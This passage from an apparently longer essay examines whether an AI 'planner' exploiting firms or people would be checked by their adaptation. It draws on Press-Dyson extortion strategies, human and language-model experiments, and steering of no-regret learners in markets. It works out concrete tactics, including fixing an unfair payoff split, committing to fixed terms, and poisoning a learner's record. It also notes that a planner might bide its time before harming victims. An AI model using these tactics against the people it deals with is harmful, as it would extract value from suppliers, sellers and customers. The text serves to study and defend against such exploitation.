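We therefore cannot tell from the size of the initial loss whether the exploited side will recover. A large, varied population can lose nearly all its members and still evolve a defence, while a small one may die out before a defence appears. Even a defence that saves the population can come too late for many of its members. Resistance saved rabbits as a species, but not most of the rabbits alive in 1950. Similarly, an economy might eventually develop resistance to an AI planner after many of its firms had gone bankrupt.

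### Where the comparison breaks down

People can spread resistance faster than rabbits can, because they can teach it to each other. Among rabbits, resistance to an infection spreads only as fast as resistant rabbits breed, but a bank that discovers a new kind of fraud can warn every other bank the same day. In terms of the example above, one resistant individual could make the whole population resistant before the next loss. This works only if the victims recognise what is happening to them and the others can use the same defence.

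But a planner also has abilities that a parasite lacks, most importantly foresight. The myxoma virus became milder because milder strains spread further, not in order to preserve its supply of rabbits. Natural selection also does not stop a parasite from destroying the hosts it needs. Solé mentions a proposed "Suicide King" effect, in which parasites evolve in a way that drives their hosts extinct. A planner could hold back to keep people from developing a defence, or wait until it could do all the damage at once.

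A parasite also depends on its hosts in a way that a planner might not. When rabbits became scarce, the most lethal strains of myxoma had trouble reaching new hosts. A planner that takes money from a firm can still spend it after the firm closes, so ruining its victims need not slow the planner down.

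## How a planner can extort an opponent that merely adapts

Some planners would hurt themselves by ruining their victims, because they need the victims to keep cooperating. Suppose a planner runs a company that depends on one supplier, and the two start a new project together every month. Each can do its share of the work properly or skimp on it. If both work properly, each gains 3 points, and if both skimp, each gains 1. If only one skimps, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Each therefore gains more that month by skimping, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither skimped than if both did.

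Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and call the two choices cooperating and defecting. When the same players meet many times, each can base its choice on what the other did before. The best-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. After it did well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980, fairness seemed to be the best policy in repeated play. But Press and Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that a player can also use repetition to take an unfair share, and that an opponent who adapts to raise its own payoff will help the player do so.

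### A strategy that fixes the split

Press and Dyson found strategies that let the planner enforce the relation

planner's payoff − 1 = χ × (opponent's payoff − 1)

The payoffs are averages over a long game, and each player gets 1 if both always defect. The planner chooses the extortion factor, χ. If χ is 3, the planner gains three points above 1 for every point the opponent gains above 1.

The planner can enforce this by remembering only the previous round. The table gives its probability of cooperating in the next round when χ is 3. The third column shows how far this probability is from the planner's previous move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The last column is the planner's gain above 1 in the previous round minus three times the opponent's.

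| Last round | Planner's probability of cooperating next | Change | Planner's gain minus three times opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the planner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because the planner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The numbers in the last column must therefore average zero too, as the relation requires.

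This argument holds however the opponent chooses its moves. Press and Dyson prove the result for general payoffs and show that a longer memory does not help the opponent. The same relation binds an opponent that remembers the last thousand rounds and one that remembers only the last round.

The opponent can still decide how many points the two players get in total. If it always defects, both get 1 point a round. If it cooperates at random half the time, it gets about 1.52 and the planner gets 2.56. If it always cooperates, both players cooperate in seven rounds out of eleven on average, and the planner defects alone in the other four. The planner then averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the opponent 21/11, or about 1.91. Each would get 3 if both always cooperated.

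Suppose the opponent starts by always defecting and makes small changes to its strategy, keeping those that raise its own payoff. If it cooperates once, it loses a point in that round. But the planner may cooperate in the following rounds, and each time it does, the opponent can defect and earn four points more than usual. On average, the opponent gains about 2.15 points this way, which is more than the point it lost, so it learns to cooperate a little. Further small changes lead it to cooperate more.

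Press and Dyson simulated such an opponent against a planner with an extortion factor of 5. The ten runs they show differ in how easily the opponent could change each part of its strategy. In all ten, the opponent ended up giving the planner its maximum of 3.94 points and scored 1.59 itself. Many further runs ended the same way, though Press and Dyson have no proof that this always happens. Learning algorithms can be extorted in this way, as the next section explains.

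In this game, then, the planner benefits when its opponent adapts. It would score only 1 point a round against an opponent that always defected, but it scores nearly four times as much against one that adapts. The planner should still limit how much it extorts. Raising the extortion factor to 10 increases its best possible payoff only from 3.73 to 4.13, while the opponent's falls from 1.91 to 1.31. As the factor grows, the opponent gains less by cooperating.

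### Refusing the split

An opponent that realises the planner might change its strategy can do better by refusing to cooperate until the planner offers fairer terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal.

When the opponent switches from always cooperating to always defecting, it loses 0.91 points a round and the planner loses 2.73. If the planner gives in and both players then cooperate, the opponent gets 3 points a round, which is 1.09 more than it got under extortion. Fifty rounds of cooperation would make up for the points it lost in 60 rounds of defecting.

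But refusal only works if the planner is paying attention and might change its strategy in response. If the planner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, the opponent hurts itself for nothing. The planner is then like the slowly evolving plants in the last section, which did well because the ants had to adjust to them. A planner that can convince others it will never reconsider has more bargaining power than one known to be flexible.

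The planner also loses points by holding out. Each round of refusal earns it 2 points fewer than fair cooperation would, and each round of full submission earns it only 0.73 points more, so it needs 2.75 rounds of submission to make up for each round of refusal. If it deals with hundreds of suppliers, it might accept that loss with the first one to discourage the rest.

Two players who both know how to extort may settle on fair terms. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* describes an experiment that trained two AI agents against each other after each had learned to extort an adapting opponent. Each agent pushed the other into cooperating more, both within single games and over the course of training. The result depended on what the agents had learned beforehand, since agents trained only against each other from the start ended in mutual defection. Rival planners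 might therefore restrain one another, but this would not protect anyone else they were extorting.

### When extortioners meet one another

The mathematician Mike Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, called the result astounding but disagreed with some commentators who took it to mean that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Extortion works against a single opponent that adapts. Tit for tat earned its reputation in large groups of players with many different strategies, where success depends on the total score over all matches. It never beats its opponent in a match, but it does well overall because both sides score highly in so many of its matches.

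A player using tit for tat also resists extortion, without needing to understand it. Tit for tat makes the two players' long-run payoffs equal, while the extortioner makes its own gain above 1 three times its opponent's. Both conditions can hold only if each player gets 1, so the two end up defecting against each other. The extortioner gains nothing because its opponent follows a fixed rule instead of adapting to raise its own payoff.

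Shulman describes a tournament of about 20 strategies that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran to test these ideas. A strategy with an extortion factor of 2 won more matches than any other except constant defection. But it came second to last in total points, again next to constant defection.

Extortioners also do badly against each other. They never cooperate after both have defected, so two of them eventually get stuck at 1 point each a round. A few extortioners with a factor of 3 among players who always cooperate earn close to 3.73 a round, while the cooperators earn nearly 3. If players imitate the more successful kind, extortioners spread and meet each other more often. Once they make up four ninths of the population, both kinds earn about 2.5, so extortioners stop spreading and have no advantage, even though the remaining cooperators still always cooperate.

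Extortioners do even worse when the other players are less trusting. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) studied a close relative of extortion, a coercive strategy that holds every opponent to exactly 2 points a round. They matched it against "Pavlov", a strategy that repeats its last move if it scored 3 or 5 and switches if it scored 0 or 1. The coercive strategy wins every match, with about 2.45 points to Pavlov's 2. But two coercive players hold each other to 2 points, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. Pavlov drove the coercive strategy to extinction even when it started with 90 per cent of the population.

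The coercive strategy can beat some other strategies, including a very forgiving cooperator. But when Adami and Hintze started populations with only the coercive strategy and let it mutate, it evolved into that same cooperator. Most mutants of a coercive strategy are not coercive, and they break up the population before it can establish itself.

Coercive players could avoid hurting each other if they recognised their own kind. Adami and Hintze considered players that carry a tag, cooperate with anyone who has the same tag and coerce everybody else. Against players who always defect, the tagged players take over if they start as more than 20 per cent of the population. If their opponents also learn to recognise and cooperate with one another, the tagged players must start as more than 69 per cent.

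Adami and Hintze expect any such advantage to be short-lived. Victims could evolve a copy of the tag, and the coercive players would then cooperate with them. If the coercive players instead identified each other by testing how an opponent responds, victims could evolve to give the right responses. Adami and Hintze compare this to the Red Queen race between parasites and hosts, but they did not simulate it or estimate how long the advantage would last. Copies of an AI system might identify each other with cryptographic signatures, which are much harder to forge than a biological marker. But signatures wouldn't stop the victims from learning to recognise one another, and that alone raised the threshold from 20 to 69 per cent.

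*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also finds that extortion cannot be the final outcome when a population evolves, though it can help cooperation get started. An extortioner loses almost nothing among constant defectors, so a few can survive there. A cooperator gets nothing from a constant defector but 1.91 from an extortioner with a factor of 3, so it has a better chance once extortioners replace some of the defectors. The paper makes an exception for two separate populations, such as a host species that can use extortion to enslave the microbes living inside it. The hosts compete with other hosts but play against the microbes, so extortioners do not have to play each other.

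*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) reports that evolution tends to favour the opposite of extortion. It studies generous strategies, which also enforce a fixed relation between the payoffs but measure it from 3, the reward for mutual cooperation. With a factor of 3, a generous player falls 1.5 points short of that reward when its opponent falls 0.5 points short. A generous player never beats its opponent, but it gets 3 points against another generous player or anyone else who cooperates. Stewart and Plotkin found that, in all but the smallest populations, generous strategies could replace any uncooperative strategy of the kind Press and Dyson discovered, and other strategies could not displace them.

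These results matter for a planner if its success leads others to copy it, or if many firms use the same AI and the copies have to deal with each other. They matter much less if there is only one planner and its opponents are people, because it then never faces a copy of itself and the outcome depends on whether people give in.

### Experiments with people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against a computer program. They did not tell the students how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. Each point was worth ten cents. Half of the students faced one of two extortion strategies, the harsher with a factor of 3, and the other half faced one of two generous strategies. Against all four, a student could expect to earn the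 most by cooperating in every round.

The extortion programs outscored the students they played but earned less than the generous programs. The harsher extortion program averaged 19.2 cents a round, about half of the 37.3 cents it would have made if the students had always cooperated. The milder one averaged 20.8 cents, and the two generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7 cents. Judging by their total pay, students made about 13 cents a round against the harsher extortion program and 28 cents against the more generous of the two generous programs.

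Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortionate programs and in 67.7 per cent against generous ones. Against the generous programs, their cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Against the extortionate programs it rose only from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students who faced extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those who faced generous ones.

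Hilbe and colleagues see this as punishment. When a student cooperated in 10 per cent fewer rounds, the harsher extortion program lost about 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1. More than half of the participants said afterwards that wanting equal outcomes had affected their decisions. The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperation paid, but Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, because the generous strategies were just as complicated and gave a comparable incentive to cooperate.

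However, many students may simply have been copying their opponent. They cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected. The extortion programs began by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, whereas the generous programs began by cooperating. A student who played something like tit for tat would therefore have cooperated much less with an extortion program than with a generous one, even without noticing that the terms were unfair. Copying protects people even from a planner they don't understand, but they may stop once they work out what would earn them more.

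Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people would give in under other conditions. Each of 256 students at Zhejiang University in China faced either the harsher extortion strategy or the more generous of the two generous strategies from the German experiment, for either 60 or 500 rounds. The researchers told half the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program and the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. Each combination of strategy, length and information had 32 students. The table shows which strategy earned more.

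| | Students knew it was a program | Students did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generosity |
| 500 rounds | Extortion | Generosity |

In the long game with informed students, the extortionate strategy averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous strategy 2.26. Students cooperated about equally with both, in 68.4 per cent of rounds against the extortionate strategy and 64.5 per cent against the generous one. Their cooperation with the extortionate strategy rose from 56.3 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 75.7 per cent in the last 100. Its average over the whole game was slightly below the 3 points a round that steady mutual cooperation would have brought, but it averaged 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

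More time was not enough by itself to help the extortioner. When students did not know they were playing a program, their cooperation with it fell over the 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. Another possible reason is that punishing a program is pointless if it cannot change its behaviour. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a person who never changed strategy.

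The two experiments agree where their conditions match, since generosity also earned more in the 60-round game with uninformed Chinese students. But their setups differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues gave students a practice game against a computer, and pen and paper to record every round, which may have made it easier to work out which choices earned the most.

Participants in both experiments also could not leave the game. Wang and colleagues point out that people can escape extortion only if they are able to leave. A planner could more easily extort a supplier with no other customers than a shopper who can buy elsewhere. The results also suggest that a planner might do better by disclosing that it is a machine with fixed terms, provided the relationship lasts long enough for people to stop resisting.

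### Later experiments

When people play other people, the extortioner can back down as well. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

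*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes a 49-round game in which some players could win a €10 bonus for outscoring their partner. Those who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners, who often defected in return. Without the bonus, the extortioners would have earned less than generous players did in a version that offered no bonus, yet they refused to cooperate more as the game went on. A planner that cares about getting ahead of its rivals as well as about its own earnings might likewise keep extorting people who resist.

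Extortion was profitable without any bonus when one side had more power. In the main experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a partner. Of the 29 players in this position, 13 became extortioners. They cooperated in 37.1 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59.2 per cent. The extortioners earned an average of 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while those who did not extort earned 22.1. A planner that could easily replace its suppliers would have the same kind of power over them.

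Researchers have begun to test language models as potential victims of extortion. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models play 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the four strategies that the German students had faced. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating after the opponent had defected, which is what an extortioner needs. Models trained to reason at length tended to defect for the immediate payoff. An extortioner would gain little from them, but they would also lose the benefits of cooperating with a fair partner. When Jung and colleagues added a short reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds, several of the reasoning models began to reward cooperation and punish defection.

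*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives a more favourable picture. In a tournament against classical strategies, language models started out cooperative, retaliated when provoked and adapted quickly when an opponent changed its behaviour. The study was not designed to test extortion, though, and quick adaptation could be a weakness against an extortioner. It also warns that a model's play depends heavily on how the prompt describes the game, so the same model might resist extortion under one company's instructions and submit under another's.

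## How a planner can steer opponents that learn

The opponent in Press and Dyson's extortion experiments improved its strategy in small steps, with no guarantee that it would do well. Computer scientists have designed learning algorithms that have such a guarantee. Businesses already use algorithms to set prices and bid for advertisements on sites such as Amazon, Airbnb and Google Ads, and Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that many of these marketplaces supply algorithms to the businesses. Such a marketplace may know exactly how its sellers learn, which would help a planner steer them.

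### Learning without regret

Suppose a seller chooses one of three prices every day. After a year it works out that it would have averaged $50 a day by always charging $9, but it actually averaged $45. Its regret is $5 a day. A no-regret learner is a player whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever its opponents do. If a_t is the opponent's action in round t, b_t is the learner's, and u is the learner's payoff, the learner's total regret is

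regret = max_b Σ_t u(a_t, b) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t)

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing its best single action every round, and the second is what it actually earned. A no-regret learner keeps regret/T close to zero when the number of rounds, T, is large.

A learner cannot achieve this by always choosing the action with the best record so far. If there are two actions, an opponent who predicts the choice can make that action score zero and the other score one point. The learner then earns nothing, although playing one of the actions every round would have earned an average of at least half a point a round. To avoid this, the learner has to randomise. A popular method, exponential weights, gives each action a weight that grows with its total payoff and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. The bound Hartline gives implies that a learner with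 three actions and payoffs between zero and $1 can hold its average regret to about 7 cents a round over 1,000 rounds and 2 cents over 10,000.

### What a planner gains by committing itself

In this example, a marketplace sets a high or low fee each day while a seller decides how much to stock. The table gives the marketplace's payoff first and the seller's second.

| | Seller stocks a little | Seller stocks a lot |
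|---|---|---|
| High fee | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Low fee | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The marketplace earns more from the high fee whatever the seller does. A seller who expects the high fee stocks a little, so the only Nash equilibrium gives the marketplace 2 and the seller 1.

Now suppose the marketplace commits itself to charging the high fee on 49 per cent of days, chosen at random. The seller has to decide how much to stock before it sees the fee. Stocking a lot earns it 0.51 a day on average and stocking a little earns 0.49, so it stocks a lot, and the marketplace averages 3.49. As the share of high-fee days approaches half, the marketplace's average approaches 3.5. That is the game's Stackelberg value, the best payoff a player can get by committing to a strategy to which the other player then responds optimally. In symbols,

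V = max v(α, b), where b is a best response to α

Here v is the planner's payoff, α is the mixture of actions it commits to, and b is the other player's response. Under this definition, if several responses are equally good for the other player, that player chooses the one the planner prefers.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a planner can get an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, given enough rounds. The planner has to know the learner's payoffs, but it doesn't have to announce its strategy or know which algorithm the learner uses. In the example, the planner charges the high fee on a random 49 per cent of days. On each day that the seller stocks a little, it earns on average 0.02 points less than it could have, so the share of days on which a no-regret seller does this must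 shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always equals or beats.

The seller's learning helps the marketplace and hurts the seller, whose payoff falls from 1 in equilibrium to about 0.5. If the seller stocked a little whatever the fee, the marketplace would do best to charge the high fee every day, and the payoffs would return to 2 for the marketplace and 1 for the seller. As with extortion, an opponent can do worse by adapting than by keeping its behavior fixed.

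Deng and colleagues also found three situations in which a planner cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. In the first, the learner has only two actions, as the seller does here. In the second, the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, which the next example illustrates. The third is a constant-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. In such a game the Stackelberg value is no higher than the equilibrium payoff, so in rock-paper-scissors a planner's average gain against any no-regret learner shrinks to zero.

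These results partly support the claim that exploitation limits itself, since a planner's advantage from exploiting these learners disappears in the long run. But a planner can still earn far more than its equilibrium payoff against an opponent that responds fully. Further learning by the seller would not reduce the marketplace's payoff of 3.49, because the seller is already responding as well as it can to the fees it faces.

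### Exploiting a long memory

A planner can earn even more than the Stackelberg value against some no-regret learners. These include mean-based learners, which nearly always play an action whose total payoff so far is at or near the highest. Formally, if one action's total is more than γT behind another's, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. Exponential weights and several other standard methods are mean-based.

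Deng and colleagues built a game in which a planner can exploit every such learner. The planner chooses between Top and Bottom, and the learner chooses between Left, Mid and Right. The planner's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner makes a profit only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. By committing to a fixed mix of Top and Bottom, it can earn at most 0 a round on average, which is the game's Stackelberg value. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the planner loses 2 a round. If it plays Top between 50 and about 91 per cent of the time, the learner plays Right, but the planner loses at least as much from Top as it gains from Bottom. If it plays Top more often than that, the learner plays Left and the planner gets nothing.

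Instead, suppose the planner plays Top for the first 500 rounds of a 1,000-round game and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always chooses the action that would have earned it the most so far. The table shows the total each action would have earned the learner.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
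| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | The game ends |

During the first half, the learner plays Left and the planner earns nothing. When the planner switches to Bottom, Left starts losing a point a round, but its lead lasts another 50 rounds. The learner then moves to Right, and the planner earns 2 points in each of the remaining 450 rounds. The planner finishes with 900 points, an average of 0.9 a round.

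From round 501 onwards, Mid would have been the learner's best choice in every round. The learner never plays it, because Mid would have lost 500 points in the first half and it would take the whole second half to make them up. The planner spent the first 500 rounds giving Mid a bad record, then benefited because the learner's totals still included those rounds. Deng and colleagues describe these running totals as a "state" that the planner can change through its actions, so exploiting the learner becomes a problem of steering that state.

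The learner has no regret in the technical sense, because its total of zero matches what its best single action would have earned. It gained 50 points from Left in the first half, lost them in the next 50 rounds, and earned nothing from Right.

A learner that uses exponential weights shifts gradually from one action to the next, so the planner loses some points. If each point of payoff raises an action's weight by about a tenth, the planner averages roughly 0.7 over 1,000 rounds and nearly 0.9 over 10,000. Deng and colleagues replace the 0.1 in the first table with a number that is smaller for longer games. Left's lead then takes a smaller share of the rounds to disappear, so the planner's average approaches 1.

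The game is artificial, but a similar weakness appears in a simple sale. Hartline reports that Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller who repeatedly faces a mean-based buyer can extract nearly all of the goods' value to that buyer. The seller would earn only the ordinary monopoly revenue from a buyer who responded optimally to a fixed pricing rule.

Planning such a campaign may be difficult in larger games. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) proves that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always get within whatever percentage of the best possible plan the planner chooses, against a learner that picks the action with the best record. However, the proof concerns short games in which the planner must distinguish a perfect score from one that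 is a single point lower. It leaves open whether a planner could efficiently find a plan that is nearly as good over many rounds, and a planner might settle for much less than the best.

### Learners that check each action separately

The learner in the example could have noticed its mistake by looking only at the rounds in which it played Right. There were 450 of them, the planner played Bottom in all of them, and Mid would have paid a point more each time. Swap regret measures mistakes of this kind. It compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing each action, whenever it played it, with some fixed alternative:

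swap regret = max_π Σ_t [u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)]

where π is a rule such as "play Mid instead of Right and keep the other actions as they are". The learner's ordinary regret was zero, but its swap regret was 450 points.

A learner with no swap regret keeps its average swap regret close to zero in long games. Hartline explains why the planner's trick fails against it. When the learner switches to Right, it in effect starts a new record for the rounds in which it plays Right, so Mid's bad record from the first half no longer keeps it from playing Mid. Mid is better from the beginning of those rounds, so the learner soon switches to Mid and the planner loses 2 a round.

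When the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret is enough. The learner can replace its first action with its second, its second with its first, or both at once. A no-regret learner would gain almost nothing from either of the first two changes. The gain from making both is the sum of those two gains, so it is also small.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) states that in games like these, where each player makes one choice a round, a learner is immune to manipulation exactly when it has no swap regret. Players in auctions also have private information, and players in poker and bargaining make several moves in a row. For such games, the paper defines a stricter measure, profile swap regret, and gives efficient algorithms that keep it low. Against a learner that uses them, a planner's total gain above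 the Stackelberg value grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

A designer can therefore protect a learner from this kind of steering, though this can slow the learner down. Blum and Mansour devised a method that runs a separate no-regret learner for each action and combines their outputs. Under the best guarantee Hartline reports for this method, a seller with 100 possible prices needs 100 times as many rounds as with ordinary exponential weights to reduce regret to the same level.

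### How slowly the limit takes hold

All these limits describe the long run, and the long run can be very long. Hartline shows that a planner's average payoff against a single learner is at most

V + C × (average swap regret)

where C depends on the game and can be as large as one likes. One of his examples works as follows, with numbers filled in. The planner earns $1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left. The learner earns one cent if the planner plays Up and the learner plays Right. All other payoffs are zero. If the planner ever plays Up, the learner's best response is Right, so the Stackelberg value is zero. But the learner loses only a cent each time it plays Left, while the planner gains a dollar, so C is 100.

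Suppose the planner always plays Up against a learner that uses exponential weights, with a learning rate set for the length of the game and for payoffs of up to $1. Over 10,000 rounds, the planner averages about 40 cents a round. Over a million rounds, it still averages about 8 cents, or $83,000 in total, while the learner's mistakes cost it only about $830. Like the investors who pay for high-speed trading races, the learner loses too little to change quickly. It would learn much faster if it knew it could never win more than a cent.

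A planner can also profit from slow learning when the players' interests are fully opposed. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Suppose the planner wins $1 if the coins differ and loses $1 if they match. The learner uses exponential weights, and the planner alternates between heads and tails. Each time the planner shows heads, the learner becomes slightly more likely to show heads in the next round, when the planner shows tails. After that round, the planner has shown heads and tails equally often, so the learner has no preference. If a dollar of payoff changes the learner's weights by about a tenth, the planner makes about 5 cents a round on average.

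The learner can reduce its loss per round by reacting less to each round. If it changes its weights by about 1 per cent per dollar in a game of 10,000 rounds, the planner makes half a cent a round, or $50 in total. If it is a tenth as sensitive and the game lasts a million rounds, the planner makes a twentieth of a cent a round, but $500 in total. Assos and colleagues proved that planners can make gains of this kind in a broad class of games with opposed interests. In longer games, the gain per round shrinks toward zero, consistent with the guarantee, but the total keeps growing. Whether that total matters depends on how fast the rounds go by and how much the learner can afford to lose.

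### Several learners at once

Most planners would face many learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each learner separately from manipulation does not protect them as a group.

In their example, a planner and two learners each choose 0 or 1 in every round. A learner earns a point if it matches the planner, and the planner earns a point if the two learners choose differently from each other. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour method, so neither has swap regret in the long run. They see the same history and therefore play 1 with the same probability, p, but each draws its own random number. The chance that they differ is

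2p(1 − p)

which is highest, at one half, when p is one half. The planner therefore wants to keep the learners undecided.

If the planner alternates between 0 and 1, neither choice ever gets more than one round ahead, the learners stay close to fifty-fifty, and the planner averages almost exactly half a point. If it flips a fair coin each round, chance produces long stretches in which one choice is well ahead. Both learners then lean the same way and agree more often, so the planner earns less. Any other fixed probability makes the lean stronger. The planner therefore does better by varying its play over time than with any fixed strategy, which Collina and colleagues call manipulation.

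The harm in this example is small. The proof guarantees a gap of only about 0.00001 points a round, though a rough calculation for a fair coin puts the real gap nearer 0.015. The learners lose almost nothing, since each matches the planner about half the time in either case. But the example shows that the usual safeguard is incomplete, because each learner checks whether it could have done better by changing its own actions, while the planner profits from the relation between the two learners' actions.

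Collina and colleagues also constructed algorithms that prevent this. Every learner uses the planner's past moves to compute the same Nash equilibrium of an artificial game, then plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. The learners need to know one another's payoffs but not the planner's, and they do not need to share random numbers. If one learner departs from the scheme in a way that would affect the others' swap regret, the others can detect it and switch to protecting themselves individually.

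But finding a Nash equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computing in large games. Collina and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. In their proof, the planner can choose a move each round whose payoff equals what one learner could have gained by switching to a particular action. The learners can keep the planner's payoff near zero only by playing close to an equilibrium, so efficient algorithms that always protected them would also find equilibria efficiently. Most computer scientists think no such algorithms exist. The planner's own task in the proof is easy by comparison, because it sees the learners' current probabilities for each action before it moves.

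The result covers games in general, but particular markets may be easier to protect. Researchers have found efficient protection for repeated auctions of a single item. In other markets, coordinating may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Collina and colleagues imagine sellers on an online marketplace who want to protect themselves against its owner. The sellers are competitors who may not trust one another, and regulators often limit what competitors can share.

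*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that a planner facing two learners is no longer guaranteed to be able to get close to the Stackelberg value. In one example, two learners do equally well under either of two arrangements, but the planner gets nothing from the first and one point from the second. The learners happen to start with the first, neither ever has a reason to change, and the planner cannot move them. In another example, the learners fall into a three-round cycle in which the planner loses a third of a point a round, although its Stackelberg value would be zero even if the learners always settled on the equilibrium that was worst for it. A planner facing several learners can still secure a weaker minimum, which allows for learners whose choices are correlated.

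### Learners that stop looking

The learners discussed so far could work out what every action would have earned. A firm usually sees only the results of the actions it took, so it can keep underestimating an option it never tries.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a *Strategy Science* article, models an industry in which every firm lets its own AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a catalogue of perhaps trillions of business models and a set of theories for predicting their results. It chooses the business model with the best forecast over a limited number of periods, observes the outcome and updates its beliefs. The article proves that the agents almost surely reach an approximate self-confirming equilibrium in finite time. In such an equilibrium, each agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, which are nearly correct for what it actually does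 but may be badly wrong for business models it has never tried.

The agents therefore stop trying new business models, probably long before they run out of them. The article's assumptions favour the AI, since each agent must have a theory that matches the true process along the path the market takes. Managers could restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue. The article assumes that only people can do this, and leaves open whether that will remain true. It also finds that managers have no reason to add one when profits are already high enough.

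In a worked example, two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. The price is $100 minus their total output, except in a tenth of periods, when it takes some other value at random. Each firm can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. At the start, each expects a profit of $837 from producing 22.5 units, $778 from 30 and $534 from 45, so both choose 22.5, which happens to be half of what a monopolist would produce. They earn about $959 each, more than they expected, so they never try anything else. Either could have made about $1,080 by switching to 30 while the other stayed at 22.5. Customers pay collusive prices, although neither firm is colluding or threatening to punish the other.

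The article's numbers let us calculate what would happen if a planner took over one of the firms, a case the article does not cover. Suppose the planner raises that firm's output to 30 units. Its profit rises to $1,080, and the rival's falls to $810. The rival's agent, still learning, gradually lowers its profit forecast for producing 22.5 units to $810. But it still expects only $778 from producing 30, so if it looks only one period ahead, it stays at 22.5, even though it would make $882 by matching the planner's output. The planner can therefore keep its extra profit indefinitely against an agent whose forecasts are accurate for every output it actually chooses.

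The planner has to avoid producing too much. If it produced 45 units, the rival's profit from producing 22.5 would drop to $513, and the rival would eventually switch to 30. The switch would be slow because the rival's forecast averages over its whole history. After 1,000 periods at the old price, it would take nearly 700 periods at the lower profit to bring the forecast below $778.

A rival that experimented would be harder to exploit. Hartline adapts no-regret algorithms for learners that see only their own results by reserving a small probability for trying every action. If the rival's agent tried 30 units in one period out of a hundred, it would need about eleven trials, or 1,100 periods, to learn that 30 was better than 22.5. It would then switch, and the planner's profit would fall from $1,080 to $882.

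## How fast weaknesses are repaired: poker, Go and software

The 1,100 periods in that example come from a model, but in poker, Go and computer security we can measure how long real weaknesses last. In each field, someone has to find the weakness and someone, often a different person, has to repair it.

### Overnight repairs in poker

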